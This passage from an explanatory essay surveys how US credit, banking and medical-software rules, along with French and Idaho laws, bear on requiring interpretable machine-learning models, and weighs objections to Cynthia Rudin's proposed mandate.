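|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 15 | 14 | 4 |
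| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| Debt | 15 | 17 | 2 | 16 | 1 |

The main reason is income under the first method and payment history under the second, and the rule accepts both. For a model that only adds points, each shortfall equals the interventional SHAP value with its sign reversed. A lender with a black-box model can also use SHAP to identify the main reasons, because the commentary allows any method that produces substantially similar results. But a model with many interactions has no fixed number of points for each factor, so it is hard to say what the results should be similar to.

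The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a complicated algorithm was no excuse for failing to give specific reasons. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is very close to Rudin's second premise. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

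The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but promises not to prioritise enforcement against companies that depart from the old guidance. The bureau still referred to the withdrawals in a January notice in the Federal Register (2026).

The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate reasons, and refused borrowers can still sue. It did remove the federal statement that a lender must be able to check its explanations. A lender that gives unfaithful reasons still breaks the rule, but the bureau is less likely to act. Regulation B has never required a readable model, although point scores make it easy to comply.

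### Guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on bank models with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It treats complexity as one source of risk and recommends more rigorous testing for more complex and important models. When a bank can't easily assess a model's theory, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

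Benchmarking resembles Rudin's second proposal, but the comparison model needn't be readable, and the bank needn't publish the result. The guidance sets no standard for how faithful an interpretability measure must be, and it excludes generative AI. It isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. A bank that buys a secret model from a vendor should still learn how the vendor designed it and check its performance, even if the bank never sees the code.

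### Software that advises doctors

The strongest incentive for readability among these rules comes from American medical law. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, it must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heart monitor.
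2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

A simple stroke score can easily meet the fourth criterion because the doctor sees every point. For other software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a plain-language description of how developers built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. A well-documented black box might therefore qualify, even though such a description doesn't explain why a particular patient got a high score. An explanation that misdescribes the calculation would defeat the purpose of the review, but a doctor who can't see the calculation may not notice the error.

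The FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026, and issued the first revision without public comment (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The new version is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program predicts an event within 24 hours, it remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA now treats urgency as a reason a doctor may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation, but doesn't define which decisions are urgent.

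This incentive does not apply to software that analyzes medical images, because such software fails the first criterion. A network that reads X-rays is a device even if it compares each patch with labelled examples, so its developer gains no exemption by making it readable. The FDA has also cleared many opaque networks that read scans.

### The nearest laws to a mandate

None of these rules contains either of Rudin's proposals. Two other rules come closer. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that a public authority can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control. The authority must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. This is stricter than Rudin's mandate in one respect, because it makes no exception for a more accurate black box. But it is much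 narrower, since it covers only administrative decisions made without human involvement.

A 2019 Idaho law requires developers of the risk scores that courts use before trial to let the public inspect the records used to build and validate them. Defendants can also review how their own scores were calculated, and nobody can refuse by claiming a trade secret. The law would have solved much of Glenn Rodríguez's problem if it had applied to parole in New York, but a developer could still comply by publishing a model that nobody can follow.

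### Objections to a mandate

EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's requirements partly because of the burden, which suggests that even a duty to explain is expensive. Requiring a readable model would add the cost of searching for one. Rudin replies that a flawed model costs more than the search, which is plausible for a state's parole score but less so for a small lender. The second proposal would take much less work, because fitting a decent additive model to an ordinary table takes minutes, though fitting a good one takes longer.

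Investors have a better complaint, because a company might spend years on a black-box medical model and lose its market when a university publishes an equally accurate readable one. Rudin thinks her proposed lump-sum payment would attract academics and charities, but somebody would have to set the price before knowing how useful the model was. She also compares sellers of black boxes to the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, which profited from their ratings without bearing the cost of errors. That comparison justifies making companies liable for mistakes, which a government could do without banning any kind of model. The investors' complaint is weak for recidivism scores, where a free three-rule list is already as accurate as the commercial product.

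Under Rudin's first proposal, hospitals would not have to accept a loss of accuracy larger than the tolerance, which largely answers some critics' fear that a mandate would force them to use less accurate models. With a tolerance of 0.005 in AUC, the lender in the earlier example would miss roughly three more defaulters in every 2,000 applicants. A regulator could set a smaller tolerance for cancer screening, but would need far more test cases to enforce it.

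The hardest problem is deciding which models count as readable. Rudin's broad definition includes models with only light constraints, such as a requirement that predicted risk rise with each late payment. A company could impose that constraint on an ensemble of 500 trees and call it interpretable. A narrow definition, such as a limit of ten inputs, would exclude good additive models and make no sense for models that analyze photographs.

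Regulators could instead specify what a user must be able to do, as the FDA's fourth criterion does. A credit rule might require a loan officer to recompute a score from the file and say how changing one entry would affect it. An inspector could test that with a few officers and some old applications. Each field would need its own test, and nobody has yet agreed on one for networks that read X-rays.
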